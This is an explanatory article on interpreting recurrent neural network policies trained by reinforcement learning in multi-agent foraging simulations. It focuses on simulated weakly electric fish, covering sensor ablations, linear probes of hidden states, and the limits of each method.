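# Mechanistic interpretability of recurrent neural network policies trained in multi-agent foraging environments

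## What is a recurrent foraging policy, and what would explain its behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does by studying the computations inside it. Most current work concerns language models. A smaller line of research, much of it by neuroscientists, concerns simulated animals that search a shared arena for food, compete for it and sometimes attack each other. A neural network with some memory of the past controls each animal. Researchers train these networks by reward, then examine their internal computations to find out how sensory input becomes movement, signalling or aggression.

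Recurrent networks, which have memory, were among the first that researchers examined in this way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count Jeffrey Elman among the field's forerunners. In 1991, he tracked the internal state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

Neuroscientists have a practical reason to build such agents. Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives*, point out that recording from several brains at once while the animals interact freely is technically hard, and not yet feasible at scale for electric fish. In a simulation, the experimenter can log every unit of every agent at every moment, switch off a sense, overwrite a memory and run the same situation again. The simulation is less realistic, though, because its fish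 are discs in a flat arena without flowing water.

*Emergent small-group foraging under variable group size, food scarcity, and sensory capabilities* (Lu, Singh and colleagues, 2025), an abstract for the neuroscience conference COSYNE, is a typical example of the setting. Lu, Singh and colleagues trained recurrent foragers in groups of 2 to 10 and varied the food supply and the agents' senses. Scarce food widened the differences in how much the agents ate, especially when they competed. In larger groups, each agent had less influence on the others.

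### One step of one agent

A policy is the trained function that turns what an agent has observed into its next action, and a recurrent policy is one whose network carries a hidden state, a vector of numbers, from one time step to the next. In the group of four fish that Singh and colleagues simulated, each fish receives an observation every 12 milliseconds. This observation is a list of numbers containing 96 readings of the electric field around the fish's body, the size of each other fish whose pulses it detects, its own size, its last action, and some displacement vectors measured from its own position. The network combines this list with its hidden state of 512 numbers, then computes an action from the updated state: how fast to swim forward, how sharply to turn, whether to emit an electric pulse (an electric organ discharge, or EOD) and whether to bite.

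The simulator then moves all four fish, keeps them from overlapping, removes any food that a fish has eaten and recalculates the electric field. Each fish receives its own reward for the step. Eating increases the reward, and getting closer to the nearest food increases it by a smaller amount. Collisions, strenuous movements, biting and being bitten reduce it. The reward has no term for signalling or cooperation. Only the training algorithm uses the reward, which is not part of the observation.

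If one fish emits a pulse, every other fish within about a metre senses it at the next step and updates its own hidden state. One of them may then turn towards or away from the source, which changes what the first fish senses a few steps later. A forager in a group is therefore always responding partly to the effects of its own earlier actions on the others.

### Why memory helps

No forager in these studies senses the whole arena, so each acts under partial observability, meaning that it senses only part of what matters for its decision. In the notation of *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021), *s* is the full state of the world, which covers every position and every piece of food, and agent *i* receives only a local view *o* = O(*s*; *i*). In the swarming study *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent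 Patch Foraging System* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2025), each forager senses along nine rays that fan out over 120 degrees in front of it and end after 120 units, or twelve body widths. It can miss a food patch that lies between two rays, behind another forager, or too far away.

A made-up forager shows what a hidden state adds. Let *o*(*t*) be 1 when a food patch is in range and 0 when it is not. The forager passes a patch and drifts out of range, and ten steps later its observation is 0. A policy without memory has to treat this moment like any other moment with no food in view, because its input is identical. Now give the forager a hidden state that consists of a single number:

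h(t+1) = 0.9 · h(t) + o(t)

Suppose the forager circles on the spot while h is above 0.3 and swims straight ahead otherwise. A sighting at step 0 sets h to 1 at step 1, and h is then multiplied by 0.9 at each step. At step 10, h is 0.39, so the forager is still circling near where it saw the food. It leaves after step 12. With a factor of 0.5, it would leave after step 2.

Every recurrent policy has the same general form:

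h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

a(t) = g(h(t))

The update f folds the new observation into the hidden state, and the readout g turns the hidden state into an action a(t), or into probabilities from which the simulator draws one. (Many implementations let the action depend on the freshly updated state, which removes a delay of one step.)

An agent can remember that it found food recently by letting one number decay. To get back to the food, it also has to keep track of how it has moved since, which is much harder. How much memory matters depends on the task. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) placed single agents in a 96 by 96 grid with sparse food patches, water and predators. Agents without memory did poorly and could not survive for long.

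Most work on foraging uses one of two types of recurrent network, which differ mainly in how they discard old information. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) introduced what is now called the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Each hidden unit has two gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step from the current input and the previous hidden state. The update gate sets how much of its old value the unit keeps and how much it replaces with a new candidate value. The reset gate sets how much of the old hidden state goes into that candidate. A GRU can therefore hold information for a long time and drop it as soon as a particular input arrives. The fish policy and the policy of Simmons-Edler and colleagues are both GRUs.

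Chaturvedi and colleagues use a continuous-time recurrent network (CTRNN), in which each unit has a time constant. At every step, the unit moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a target that depends on the sensory input and the other units. The fraction is the length of the step divided by the time constant, so a unit with a large time constant changes slowly. The time constants are learned during training and then fixed. Cho and colleagues describe their gated recurrent unit (GRU) as an adaptive variant of leaky integration. Its leak rate varies with the input and the network's state, whereas a CTRNN unit leaks at a constant rate. Feedback between CTRNN units can still preserve a memory for much longer than any single time constant.

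### How training produces the policy

Both f and g are learned rather than written by hand. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment while an algorithm adjusts their network weights to increase their reward. Singh and colleagues use a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO runs the current policy for a while and records what happens. It then adjusts the weights to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely, discards the recording and starts again.

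"Better than expected" needs a number, the advantage A. It comes from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the future reward V from a given situation. In its simplest form the advantage of an action is

A = reward + γ · V(next situation) − V(current situation)

where γ is slightly below 1 and discounts what comes later. PPO then compares how probable the action is under the new weights and under the old ones. Calling that ratio ρ, it maximises the average of

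min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clipping removes the gain from large changes to the policy. With ε = 0.2, if an action had a 10% chance and turned out well, the algorithm gains nothing by raising that chance above 12%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any such limit, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

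When there are several agents, an agent's local view is a poor basis for predicting its reward. A fish may go hungry because it turned the wrong way, or because a competitor just outside its sensing range got to the food first. As Yu and colleagues explain, the critic is used only during training, so it can receive information that the policy never gets. In the fish model, it receives the observations of all agents. The policy still acts on its own observations alone, so during a test, any information in its hidden state about the others has to come through its own senses. On a large set of combat scenarios from the game StarCraft, Yu and colleagues found very similar results with a critic limited to the local view. But their agents all shared one team reward, while each fish has its own, so this result may not apply to the fish model.

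All the fish also use the same weights, an arrangement called parameter sharing. Each fish keeps its own hidden state, so they can do different things at the same moment. A fish's size is part of its observation, so the same weights can also make large and small fish behave differently. Yu and colleagues share weights too, because it makes learning more efficient. When interpreting such a policy, however, a change to the weights changes every agent in the arena.

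Chaturvedi and colleagues use an evolutionary search instead of the critic and the step-by-step reward. Their CTRNN has 40 hidden units and 3,080 adjustable parameters. The search algorithm, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), maintains a bell-shaped probability distribution over possible sets of parameters. In each generation it draws 300 sets and gives each to a different forager, and the foragers compete for 400 patches in the same arena for 5,000 steps. A forager's score is the amount of resource it holds at the end, averaged over eight starting configurations, and the algorithm shifts its distribution towards the high scorers. After 2,000 generations, the researchers took the centre of the distribution as the finished policy. So all the foragers had the same parameters in the tests, although each forager in training had neighbours with slightly different ones.

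### Four claims about a trained policy

The weights stop changing once training ends. Explanations of the trained policy's behaviour vary widely in strength, so it helps to number them.

1. An input affects behaviour.
2. A researcher can decode a variable from the hidden state.
3. The network uses that variable.
4. The weights account for the computation, step by step.

The forager with the single number h can illustrate all four levels if it has a second hidden unit, k, that follows the same rule as h but has no effect on the action. At level 1, setting the food input to zero (a sensor ablation) stops the forager from ever circling again. This shows that the input matters, but not what the hidden state does. At level 2, a linear model fitted to the hidden state (a linear probe) predicts whether the forager met food recently, and it works equally well on h and k. Level 3 requires an intervention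 on the hidden state itself. Setting h to 1 in an empty stretch of the arena makes the forager start to circle, while setting k to 1 has no effect. At level 4, the factor 0.9 and the threshold 0.3 are enough to calculate that one sighting produces twelve steps of circling. We can also predict, without running the case, that sightings on two successive steps would produce eighteen steps after the second.

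The step from level 2 to level 3 causes the most trouble because trained networks can contain units like k. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of mostly language research, Belinkov (2021) notes that early studies largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds. Later researchers tested this by altering or removing the decoded property. Some found that the model relied on it, while others found that it did not always do so. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes how interpretability research in general tends to produce false positives of this sort.

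An intervention can also mislead, because a strong enough push to the hidden state will probably disturb a forager's path whatever the push represents. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore calls for a control specific to the variable in question. In a forager, that could mean comparing a push along the "food nearby" direction with equally large pushes along directions that encode something else. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, an intervention supports the claim that a change at that location alters behaviour under the tested conditions. Even a well-controlled intervention does not establish that this is the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold in new conditions.

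Joshi and colleagues sort evidence by the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals (what would have happened in one particular case). The four levels above are instead ordered by how much of the network's internals a claim covers. Because level 1 uses an intervention and level 2 only association, a level 2 result can be weaker causal evidence than a level 1 ablation. The "influence" that Lu and colleagues measured may also be weak causal evidence. They used a form of Granger causality, which tests whether one agent's past helps to predict another's future, and two agents that react to the same food patch at different moments could pass that test without affecting each other.

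*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons why some of this work is also harder in foragers than in language models. First, the test data must be coherent trajectories that the agent could actually experience, so researchers cannot simply assemble a list of test cases, and their choice of trajectories determines which situations the analysis covers. Second, the existing tools for reading hidden states come from language processing and are poorly suited to linking those states with an environment and with behaviour.

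Level 4 is difficult because the networks are so large. The swarming controller's 3,080 numbers are already far too many to read off like the two in the example, and the GRU layer of the fish policy alone has about 1.6 million weights. An account at that level has to simplify first, by finding the few units or directions that matter for one piece of behaviour and then studying only the weights that connect them.

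## Which sensory inputs drive foraging and social behaviour?

Level 1 claims, that an input affects behaviour, are the easiest to test because a researcher can remove the input and see what changes. Singh and colleagues did this with each sense of their simulated electric fish, in a paper first posted in November 2025 and later revised. To interpret the results, we need to know what each sense can detect and what the fish were rewarded for in training.

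### The simulated fish

Each fish is 2 cm across and lives in a rectangular tank. During training, the simulator chose the tank's length and width at random between 40 cm and 3 m for each episode, and laid out the food either evenly or in round patches. Food does not grow back during a foraging episode, so every pellet one fish eats leaves less for the others.

A fish's maximum swimming and turning speeds scale with its size. The fish pulses or bites whenever the network's output for that action crosses a threshold. A bite works only if another fish is within a fixed radius, and it yields no food. The fish eats automatically, without a separate action, when food enters its eating zone.

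Written out, the reward for one step is:

reward = food + approach − bitten − bite − collision − effort

The reward's approach term is proportional to the decrease in distance to the nearest food, divided by the tank's perimeter. The simulator calculates it from the true positions, so a fish can earn reward for approaching food that it cannot yet sense. When one fish bites another, the simulator multiplies the victim's penalty by 1 + (biter's size − victim's size), so a small fish loses more when a large fish bites it than a large fish loses when a small fish bites it. The biter also receives a small penalty, so biting can benefit a fish only indirectly, for example by driving a competitor away from food. Large fish in the trained groups eat more and bite more, but the penalties and speed limits depend on size from the start, so this hierarchy did not emerge entirely from training.

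The reward has no term for pulses, so training can shape a fish's pulsing only through its consequences. A pulse reveals nearby objects to the fish that emits it and also gives information to that fish's competitors.

The policy passes the observation through two memoryless layers before it reaches the 512-unit GRU. The critic is a separate network of the same design. Each training run lasted 5 million steps, or about 17 hours of simulated time. Singh and colleagues trained 20 policies from different seeds and picked one for detailed study, partly because its larger fish ate more. They ran all their sensor ablations on that policy.

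### Three electric senses

The model imitates mormyrids, an African family of weakly electric fish with three classes of electroreceptor. The simulated fish has a version of each.

| Sensor | Receptors | What it detects | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mormyromast | 36 | Distortions that objects cause in the field of a pulse, whether the fish's own or another's | 5 cm for food, 10 cm for fish |
| Ampullary | 24 | Weak, constant electric fields of food and fish | 4 cm for food, 8 cm for fish |
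| Knollenorgan | 12 for each other fish | Pulses of other fish | 100 cm |

The fish uses its mormyromasts for active sensing. Each pulse creates an electric field around the fish, and a nearby object distorts that field. The pattern of distortion on the skin is the object's electric image. Singh and colleagues calculate that, for a pellet 5 cm away, the fish's own field at the skin is about a million times stronger than the distortion. The simulator therefore subtracts the field the pulse would produce with no object nearby and passes on only the remainder.

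Images also fade quickly with distance, because the field weakens on its way to the object and the distortion weakens again on its way back. In the simulation, each falls off with roughly the cube of the distance, so the image falls off with about the sixth power. A logarithmic scale compresses this range into readings between −1 and 1. By the model's formulas, moving a pellet directly in front of a receptor from 5 cm to 2.5 cm away makes the distortion about 150 times stronger but raises the reading by only about 0.36. Any field below the receptor's threshold gives a reading of exactly 0.

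Ampullary receptors detect the weak fields of food and fish, so they work without any pulse. Knollenorgans respond only to other fish's pulses. Each one registers only the sign of the local field, and the pattern of signs around the body gives the emitter's direction but not its distance. The agent receives the emitter's size as a separate number alongside these readings, and no other part of the observation gives another fish's size directly.

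A fish can sense food more than 5 cm away only when another fish's pulse illuminates it. In a sizable tank, it therefore spends much of its time searching without any direct information about food.

### Removing one sense at a time

For the main ablations, Singh and colleagues put four fish in a 70 by 70 cm tank with patchy food and disabled one class of sensor at a time. The tank measures 99 cm from corner to corner, so every fish was always within Knollenorgan range of the others. As a control, they also ran the ablations on a single fish. A fish in a group can go hungry because it fails to find food or because it does badly against its competitors, and testing a fish alone rules out the second cause.

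Losing either short-range sense, Mormyromast or Ampullary, reduced the amount of food eaten in the group. It did the same in the solitary fish. These senses therefore help a fish to find food whether or not it has company. (The paper gives the direction and significance of these effects in its text, and their sizes only in plots.)

Neither loss stopped the fish from eating, probably in part because the two senses overlap. A fish without Mormyromasts can still detect food at 4 cm, and a fish without Ampullary receptors can detect it at 5 cm. A fish that swims through a patch will also run into some pellets by chance. Because the two senses can partly substitute for each other, removing them one at a time underestimates their combined contribution. Singh and colleagues also tested fish with two sensor classes missing and with every sensor off, which is the right way to measure that contribution,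 but their text discusses only the single removals.

Real fish show a similar pattern. In *Finding Food*, von der Emde and Bleckmann (1998) trained mormyrids to search a tank in complete darkness for two insect larvae. They then cut the nerve supply to the electric organ in five of the fish, which ended active sensing. Four took longer to find the larvae, and the fifth was as fast as before. In other tests, individuals favoured different combinations of senses and could switch to another when one failed, which may explain why they could often cope with the loss. The simulated fish have much less scope to compensate because their weights no longer change, so they can do so only in ways that training has already built into the policy.

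Removing the Knollenorgans, by contrast, hardly changed how much the group ate, but it made the fish pulse more, bite each other more and stay closer together. Singh and colleagues conclude that the fish use this sense mainly for social coordination, and they predict that blocking it in real groups would increase aggression and reduce spacing without much harm to foraging.

The social effect looks real, but its cause is less clear. Bites require another fish within reach, so biting may have increased because the fish were closer together. Comparing how often a fish bites when a neighbour is already within reach, with and without the Knollenorgans, would show whether proximity explains the increase. Removing the Knollenorgans also deprives a fish of the direction of its neighbours' pulses and probably of the number that gives each neighbour's size. A small fish may get bitten more because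 it no longer senses where the others are, or because it can no longer distinguish a large neighbour from a small one. Removing only the size number would be an easy way to test between these explanations.

Knollenorgans may still be useful for finding food. Ablating them made no detectable difference in a small tank, where no patch is ever far away. In a larger tank, the pulses of a feeding fish could lead others to a distant patch, and one of the paper's two-fish tests gives some support for this. Singh and colleagues compared each ablation with the intact policy using Dunnett's test, which allows for several comparisons with the same control. However, they did not correct for the number of behaviours they measured, and they describe the tests as exploratory, so the statistics call for some caution.

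### Own pulses and other fish's pulses

A fish can sense its surroundings using the pulses of nearby fish as well as its own. Suppose a pellet lies between two fish, 8 cm from fish A and 2 cm from fish B. In the simulation, a pulse weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so B's pulse is about 4³ = 64 times as strong as A's when it reaches the pellet. The resulting distortion travels the same distance to A's skin in either case. The pellet is outside the 5 cm range of A's own pulses, but B's pulse gives A an image of it about 64 times as strong as A's own pulse can.

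Pedraja and Sawtell (2023), in *Collective Sensing in Electric Fish*, found evidence that real mormyrids benefit from their neighbours' pulses. In their model of a realistic fish body, a neighbour's pulses extended the detection range up to threefold. They estimate that a fish alone would need to increase the current from its own pulses about a hundredfold to match that gain. They then tested five live fish, each in a tank with artificial pulse emitters and an array of objects whose electrical properties could be switched remotely. A fish that notices such a change briefly speeds up its pulsing. With an emitter on, the fish noticed changes in objects that they had seldom or never reacted to with it off.

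Singh and colleagues could completely separate the two kinds of image in the simulation. They placed four fish in a very small tank (40 by 40 cm) with evenly spread food and ran 30 episodes in each of three conditions. The Mormyromasts worked normally in the first condition, received only images from the fish's own pulses in the second, and received only images from other fish's pulses in the third. The Ampullary receptors worked in all three conditions.

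Fish ate "drastically" less when they lost the images from others' pulses, but losing the images from their own pulses did not significantly change how much they ate.

This result can hold even though a fish in the solo control, which has only its own pulses to work with, eats less without its Mormyromasts. A fish's own images are useful when it is alone, but three close neighbours supply plenty of others. The finding therefore applies to a crowded tank and should weaken as the fish spread out.

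The comparison is further complicated because the fish changed how often they pulsed. Fish with only their own images pulsed less than normal, so they had fewer images they could use. Fish with only others' images pulsed more, which gave the whole group more images to use. Both changes push food intake in the direction that Singh and colleagues found, so some of the difference in food intake may come from the altered pulse rates and not from the value of the images. An experiment that held every fish's pulse rate fixed would show how much. Pedraja and Sawtell's detection test did not have this problem, because the live fish kept the same average interval between pulses, 54.6 milliseconds, whether the emitters were on or off.

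The simulated physics may also exaggerate the benefit. The model's parameters include a "cons-image scaling factor" of 100, where a cons-image is an image from another fish's pulse. If this factor multiplies the strength of those images, as its name suggests, then even a pellet at equal distances from two fish produces a far stronger image from the neighbour's pulse than from the fish's own. The steep falloff with distance also increases the benefit. Pedraja and Sawtell found that in a realistic fish, own images fade with about the fourth power of distance and others' images with about the square. At those rates, the advantage in the example of fish A and B would be about 16-fold instead of 64-fold. Evidence from live animals supports the idea that neighbours' pulses can help a fish sense objects, but only this model supports the idea that a fish in company can do without its own pulses.

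### Curved paths to a target

Ablations show whether a sense matters, but to find out how electric sensing shapes the way a fish moves, Singh and colleagues compared it with ray casting. In ray casting, straight lines radiate from the agent's body, and each returns the type and distance of the object it hits. For this comparison, they trained separate agents on a simpler task: reaching another fish that stayed in one place and pulsed at every step. The reward consisted of a bonus for arriving, a smaller one for getting closer and a small penalty for time, with no food and no biting.

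In 100 trials, each starting at least 20 cm from the target, the electric agents swam along curved paths, while the ray-casting agents swam nearly straight to the target. The electric agents' headings also clustered around the local direction of the target's field, pointing either with or against it.

The curve follows from the shape of the field. A fish's electric organ has a positive and a negative pole, and the field lines bend from one to the other, so at most places the local line does not point at the source. *Short-Range Orientation in Electric Fish* (Shieh, Wilson and colleagues, 1996) describes how real fish align their bodies with the local field and keep adjusting as they swim, which takes them to the source by a longer but reliable route.

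Differences among mormyrid fish species parallel the comparison with ray casting. *Sensory Specializations of Mormyrid Fish Are Associated with Species Differences* (2019) compares species with electroreceptors spread over the body to one with receptors clustered on the head. The species with spread-out receptors followed curved field lines to a simulated fish. The species with clustered receptors, which also has an enlarged visual system, took shorter and straighter paths.

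The simulation supports the view that curved paths come from the electric sense rather than the task. Which property of the sense is responsible is less clear, because the rays differ from the electric receptors both in pointing straight at the target and in supplying its distance. Rays without distance information would be a closer match. However, the headings cluster along the field, which suggests that the field's shape is responsible.

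Shieh and colleagues also ran an experiment that would be worth repeating on the simulated fish. They let a South American electric fish, *Gymnotus carapo*, swim halfway to a pulsing electrode and then switched the electrode off. The fish failed to find it in 53 of 80 trials. In 240 control trials, where the electrode stayed on, the fish either found it or did not respond. Even when the fish reached the silent electrode, it seemed to be swimming at random. Shieh and colleagues infer that the fish had not mapped the source's location and relied on the field at each moment. The simulated target never stopped pulsing, so the homing test doesn't show whether the agents use their recurrent memory to reach it.

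### The limits of sensor ablation

When an experimenter removes a sensor from a trained policy, the network still needs a number for that input, and the choice of number can determine the result. For example, the forager with one hidden number from the previous section followed the rule h(t+1) = 0.9 · h(t) + o(t) and circled whenever h was above 0.3. Replacing the food input o with any constant removes all information about food, but the forager's behaviour depends on the constant. If the experimenter uses 0, h decays to 0 and the forager ends up swimming straight ahead for ever. If food is normally in range a tenth of the time and the experimenter uses this average, 0.1, h settles at 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 and the forager circles for ever.

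Singh and colleagues do not state which value replaces a disabled sensor's reading. Zero seems likely, because they fill the slots of absent fish with zeros when they test smaller groups. But these sensors also normally read zero when nothing is in range. A fish whose Mormyromasts are set to zero gets the same readings from them as a fish in empty water, so it may behave as it learned to behave there, even with food beside it.

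Ablation can also create combinations of inputs that never occurred in training. With the Knollenorgans disabled, a neighbour's pulse can still produce images through the Mormyromasts, so the network receives the images without detecting the pulse itself. This cannot happen when all sensors are working. The extra biting and pulsing might be a response to this unfamiliar combination, in which case they would reveal little about what the Knollenorgans do in an intact fish. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents can fail in unfamiliar conditions, and argue that their varied training partly guards against this. But they describe varying positions, food layouts and social situations, and do not mention training with missing sensors.

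An experimenter can make the inputs less unfamiliar by feeding the disabled sensor readings recorded in another episode. These values are realistic but unconnected to the current surroundings, and they can still conflict with the other senses. Sensors can also be disabled at random during training, so that the policy has experience of the loss. Training a new policy without the sensor avoids unfamiliar inputs entirely, but it tests whether a fish can learn to forage without that sense, whereas an ablation tests whether an existing policy depends on it. The conditions that Lu and colleagues varied, including the agents' senses, changed how closely their groups kept together, but such a comparison does not show how any one policy uses its inputs.

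Even a perfect ablation would not show how the network uses the input it loses. For example, spacing is lost without Knollenorgans, but this does not show how the intact policy maintains it. The policy might turn away from each pulse as it arrives, without using memory, or it might combine many pulses into an estimate of each neighbour's position and steer by that estimate between pulses. Removing the input would reduce spacing in either case. Switching the sensor off in the middle of an episode would give some evidence of which mechanism is at work, since a policy that relies on memory should keep its distance for a while after the signals stop. It would not identify the hidden units that hold the memory.

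## What information does the hidden state carry?

Researchers have to read the hidden state to find out what a fish retains from its neighbours' pulses. Most start with a linear probe. If the probe predicts a variable well, that supports the level 2 claim that the hidden state contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

### How to fit a probe

Singh and colleagues drew up a list of 28 variables to look for in their electric fish, from the distance to the nearest food to whether another fish had just bitten this one. The procedure for each is the same:

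1. Run the trained policy with its weights fixed, and record a fish's 512 hidden-state numbers, h, at every step.
2. Take the true value of the target variable, y, from the simulator at the same steps.
3. Set some episodes aside. In the others, find the weights w and the constant b that bring w · h + b as close as possible to y, measured by squared error.
4. Use those weights to predict y in the episodes set aside, and score the predictions.
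5. Subtract the score of a baseline that always predicts the average of y in the training episodes.

They then repeat the last three steps with other episodes set aside, and average the results.

Keeping whole episodes together when splitting the data matters because steps are only 12 milliseconds apart, so the hidden state barely changes from one to the next. If single steps were split at random between training and test data, nearly every test step would have a near-duplicate in the training data, and the probe could score well by memorising. The probe could also predict a fish's size just by recognising the episode, since size stays constant throughout.

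The score is the held-out R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average of y in the held-out episodes. A perfect probe scores 1. Suppose the true distances at three held-out steps are 10, 20 and 30 cm, and the probe predicts 12, 20 and 27 cm. The squared errors add up to 13 and the squared deviations from the average add up to 200, so R² is 0.935. If the average distance in the training episodes was 22 cm, the baseline predicts 22 cm every time and scores −0.06. The corrected score is 0.935 − (−0.06) = 0.995.

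Subtracting the baseline raised the score in this example. With this formula, subtraction can never lower the score, because no constant guess scores above 0. The baseline gives probe scores a common zero point across different sets of episodes, but it doesn't prevent misleading results.

For angles, Singh and colleagues fitted one linear probe to the cosine and another to the sine, and averaged the two R² values. Fitting the raw angle would cause errors because headings of 359° and 1° point almost the same way but are far apart as numbers. A linear probe fitted to both could predict the value halfway between them, 180°, which points backwards. Sine and cosine change smoothly as the angle passes 360°, and together they determine the angle.

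### Neighbours, food and the electric field

For the main decoding test, Singh and colleagues put two fish in a tank of 160 by 40 cm. The variables that decoded best were the distance to the other fish, whether any fish was within Knollenorgan range, and how many were. The strength of the field at the Mormyromasts and the distance to the nearest wall came next. (The R² values themselves appear only in plots.)

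The three results at the top of this ranking all concern the distance between the two fish. With only two fish in the tank, the number of others in range is either 0 or 1, so it is the same variable as whether any fish is in range. Both record whether that distance is within 100 cm.

Good decoding of distance is more surprising, since Knollenorgans do not register distance and the short-range senses detect another fish only within 10 cm. The network might infer distance, for example from how the direction of the pulses changes as the fish swims. But a probe can also score well when the hidden state contains only coarse information about distance. Suppose the distances are spread evenly between 0 and 150 cm, and the hidden state contains only whether the other fish is closer than 100 cm. An even spread over a width L has variance L²/12, so the total variance is 150²/12 = 1,875. The average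 variance within the two groups is ⅔ · 100²/12 + ⅓ · 50²/12 = 625. This yes-or-no fact alone therefore gives an R² of 1 − 625/1,875, or two thirds. Fitting and testing the probe only on steps where the other fish is between 10 and 100 cm away would show whether the hidden state contains anything finer.

Even the yes-or-no fact takes some memory, because the other fish does not pulse at every step. One hidden unit that jumps with each pulse and then decays, like the number h in the made-up forager, would be enough.

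The distance and direction of the nearest food tended to decode better when food was within sensing range, while the distance to the other fish decoded reliably either way. We would expect this from a policy that senses food only at close range. The improvement is probably larger than the R² values suggest, because R² measures error relative to how much the target varies. If food distances have a standard deviation of 1.5 cm when food is near and 20 cm when it is far, an R² of 0.5 corresponds to a typical error of about 1 cm in the first case and 14 cm in the second.

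Singh and colleagues also probed the agents that they had trained separately to swim to a constantly pulsing fish. They tried to decode the angle between the agent's heading and the target's electric field at the agent's body, and the angle between its heading and the straight line to the target. The first angle decoded substantially better, so they conclude that the network "represents field-line geometry rather than Euclidean geometry".

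However, the input alone nearly determines the field angle. The 12 Knollenorgans for each neighbour sit 30° apart, and each reading is positive where the field points out of the body and negative where it points in. The pattern of signs changes with every 30° turn of the field, so one observation gives the angle to within 15°. If the field is uniform across the body and all angles are equally common, a weighted sum of the 12 signs gives an R² of about 0.98. The straight-line angle is harder to get because it also depends on which way the target is facing. A network that only passed on its latest input would therefore produce the same result. The finding does fit the agents' curved swimming paths, since an agent that follows the field does not need the straight-line angle.

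### What to compare a probe with

The obvious check is to fit the same probe to the raw observations, using the same targets and held-out episodes. Only the hidden state's improvement over the raw observations can come from memory or computation. Singh and colleagues report no such comparison. It would also clear up what the "egocentric displacement vectors" in the fish's input measure, which they don't specify. The vectors probably describe the fish's own movement, but if any pointed to another fish, the distance to that fish would be easy to calculate from the input.

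A probe on the hidden state can predict better than one on the latest observation just because the hidden state retains earlier observations, so a stricter comparison is with a probe that is given the recent history as well. One second of history in the fish model is 83 observations of about 100 numbers each, or more than 8,000 inputs. With that many inputs, an ordinary linear fit will pick up chance patterns in the training episodes, so it needs a penalty on large weights. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which probes a language model for signs that it will fail at a task, sets this penalty fairly by choosing its strength on a further split of the training data, without using the test data. If the hidden state still predicts better than the history, the network has either retained something older or combined its inputs in a way that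 a weighted sum cannot.

The same study compares its probes with a baseline that uses only how far the run has progressed. Probes of foraging policies need this baseline too, because food does not grow back during an episode. The nearest pellet therefore tends to get further away over time, and any hidden unit that drifts steadily over an episode will help to predict the distance to food. The researchers also ran their probes on random noise and on shuffled labels, where a sound procedure should find nothing, and on a feature that encodes the answer, where it should succeed.

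*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper warns that probing and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes its inputs and retains traces of them for a while, which a probe can combine in useful ways.

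### Decoding from untrained networks

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) modelled an experiment in which a mouse smells an odour and receives a drop of liquid as a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The reward always came in one version, but 10% of trials in the other had no reward, so a mouse still waiting after two seconds could not be sure whether the reward was late or would never come. An ideal observer would track this uncertainty with a belief, which assigns a probability to each of the 25 states the task could be in.

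Hennig and colleagues trained GRUs with 50 hidden units to predict future reward from the odours and rewards alone, without training them to represent beliefs. They then added a little noise to each unit, so that the fit could not rely on tiny differences in activity, and fitted a linear model from the hidden state to the ideal observer's 25 probabilities. The average held-out R² over 12 networks was 0.61 for the version in which reward was certain and 0.67 for the other version.

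Before training, the same networks scored 0.38 and 0.41. Training clearly improved the decoding, but a reader who saw only the 0.67 would greatly overestimate its effect. Larger untrained networks gave better decoding still. When Hennig and colleagues tuned the scale of the random recurrent weights so that traces of past inputs lasted longer, they could decode both beliefs and reward predictions well from networks with untrained recurrent weights.

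Training mattered more for how the hidden state changes over time. In the version with missing rewards, an ideal observer who smells the odour but gets no reward should stop expecting one after 15 steps of 200 milliseconds, just after the latest possible reward. After a reward, the observer's belief should settle sooner, because the next odour can come after about 10 steps. Hennig and colleagues let each network settle into its resting state, gave it a single odour or reward, and counted the steps until it returned. Every trained network tested took longer to return after an odour than after a reward, as the beliefs do. Although the tuned random networks contained the information, they took around 200 steps to return after an odour and, on average, just as long after a reward.

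Trained networks with only two hidden units predicted reward accurately, although much less of the belief could be decoded from them than from larger networks. Accurate prediction therefore did not require a full set of beliefs. A policy can succeed without encoding a variable that a researcher would consider natural for the task, and a larger network that does encode the variable may not rely on it.

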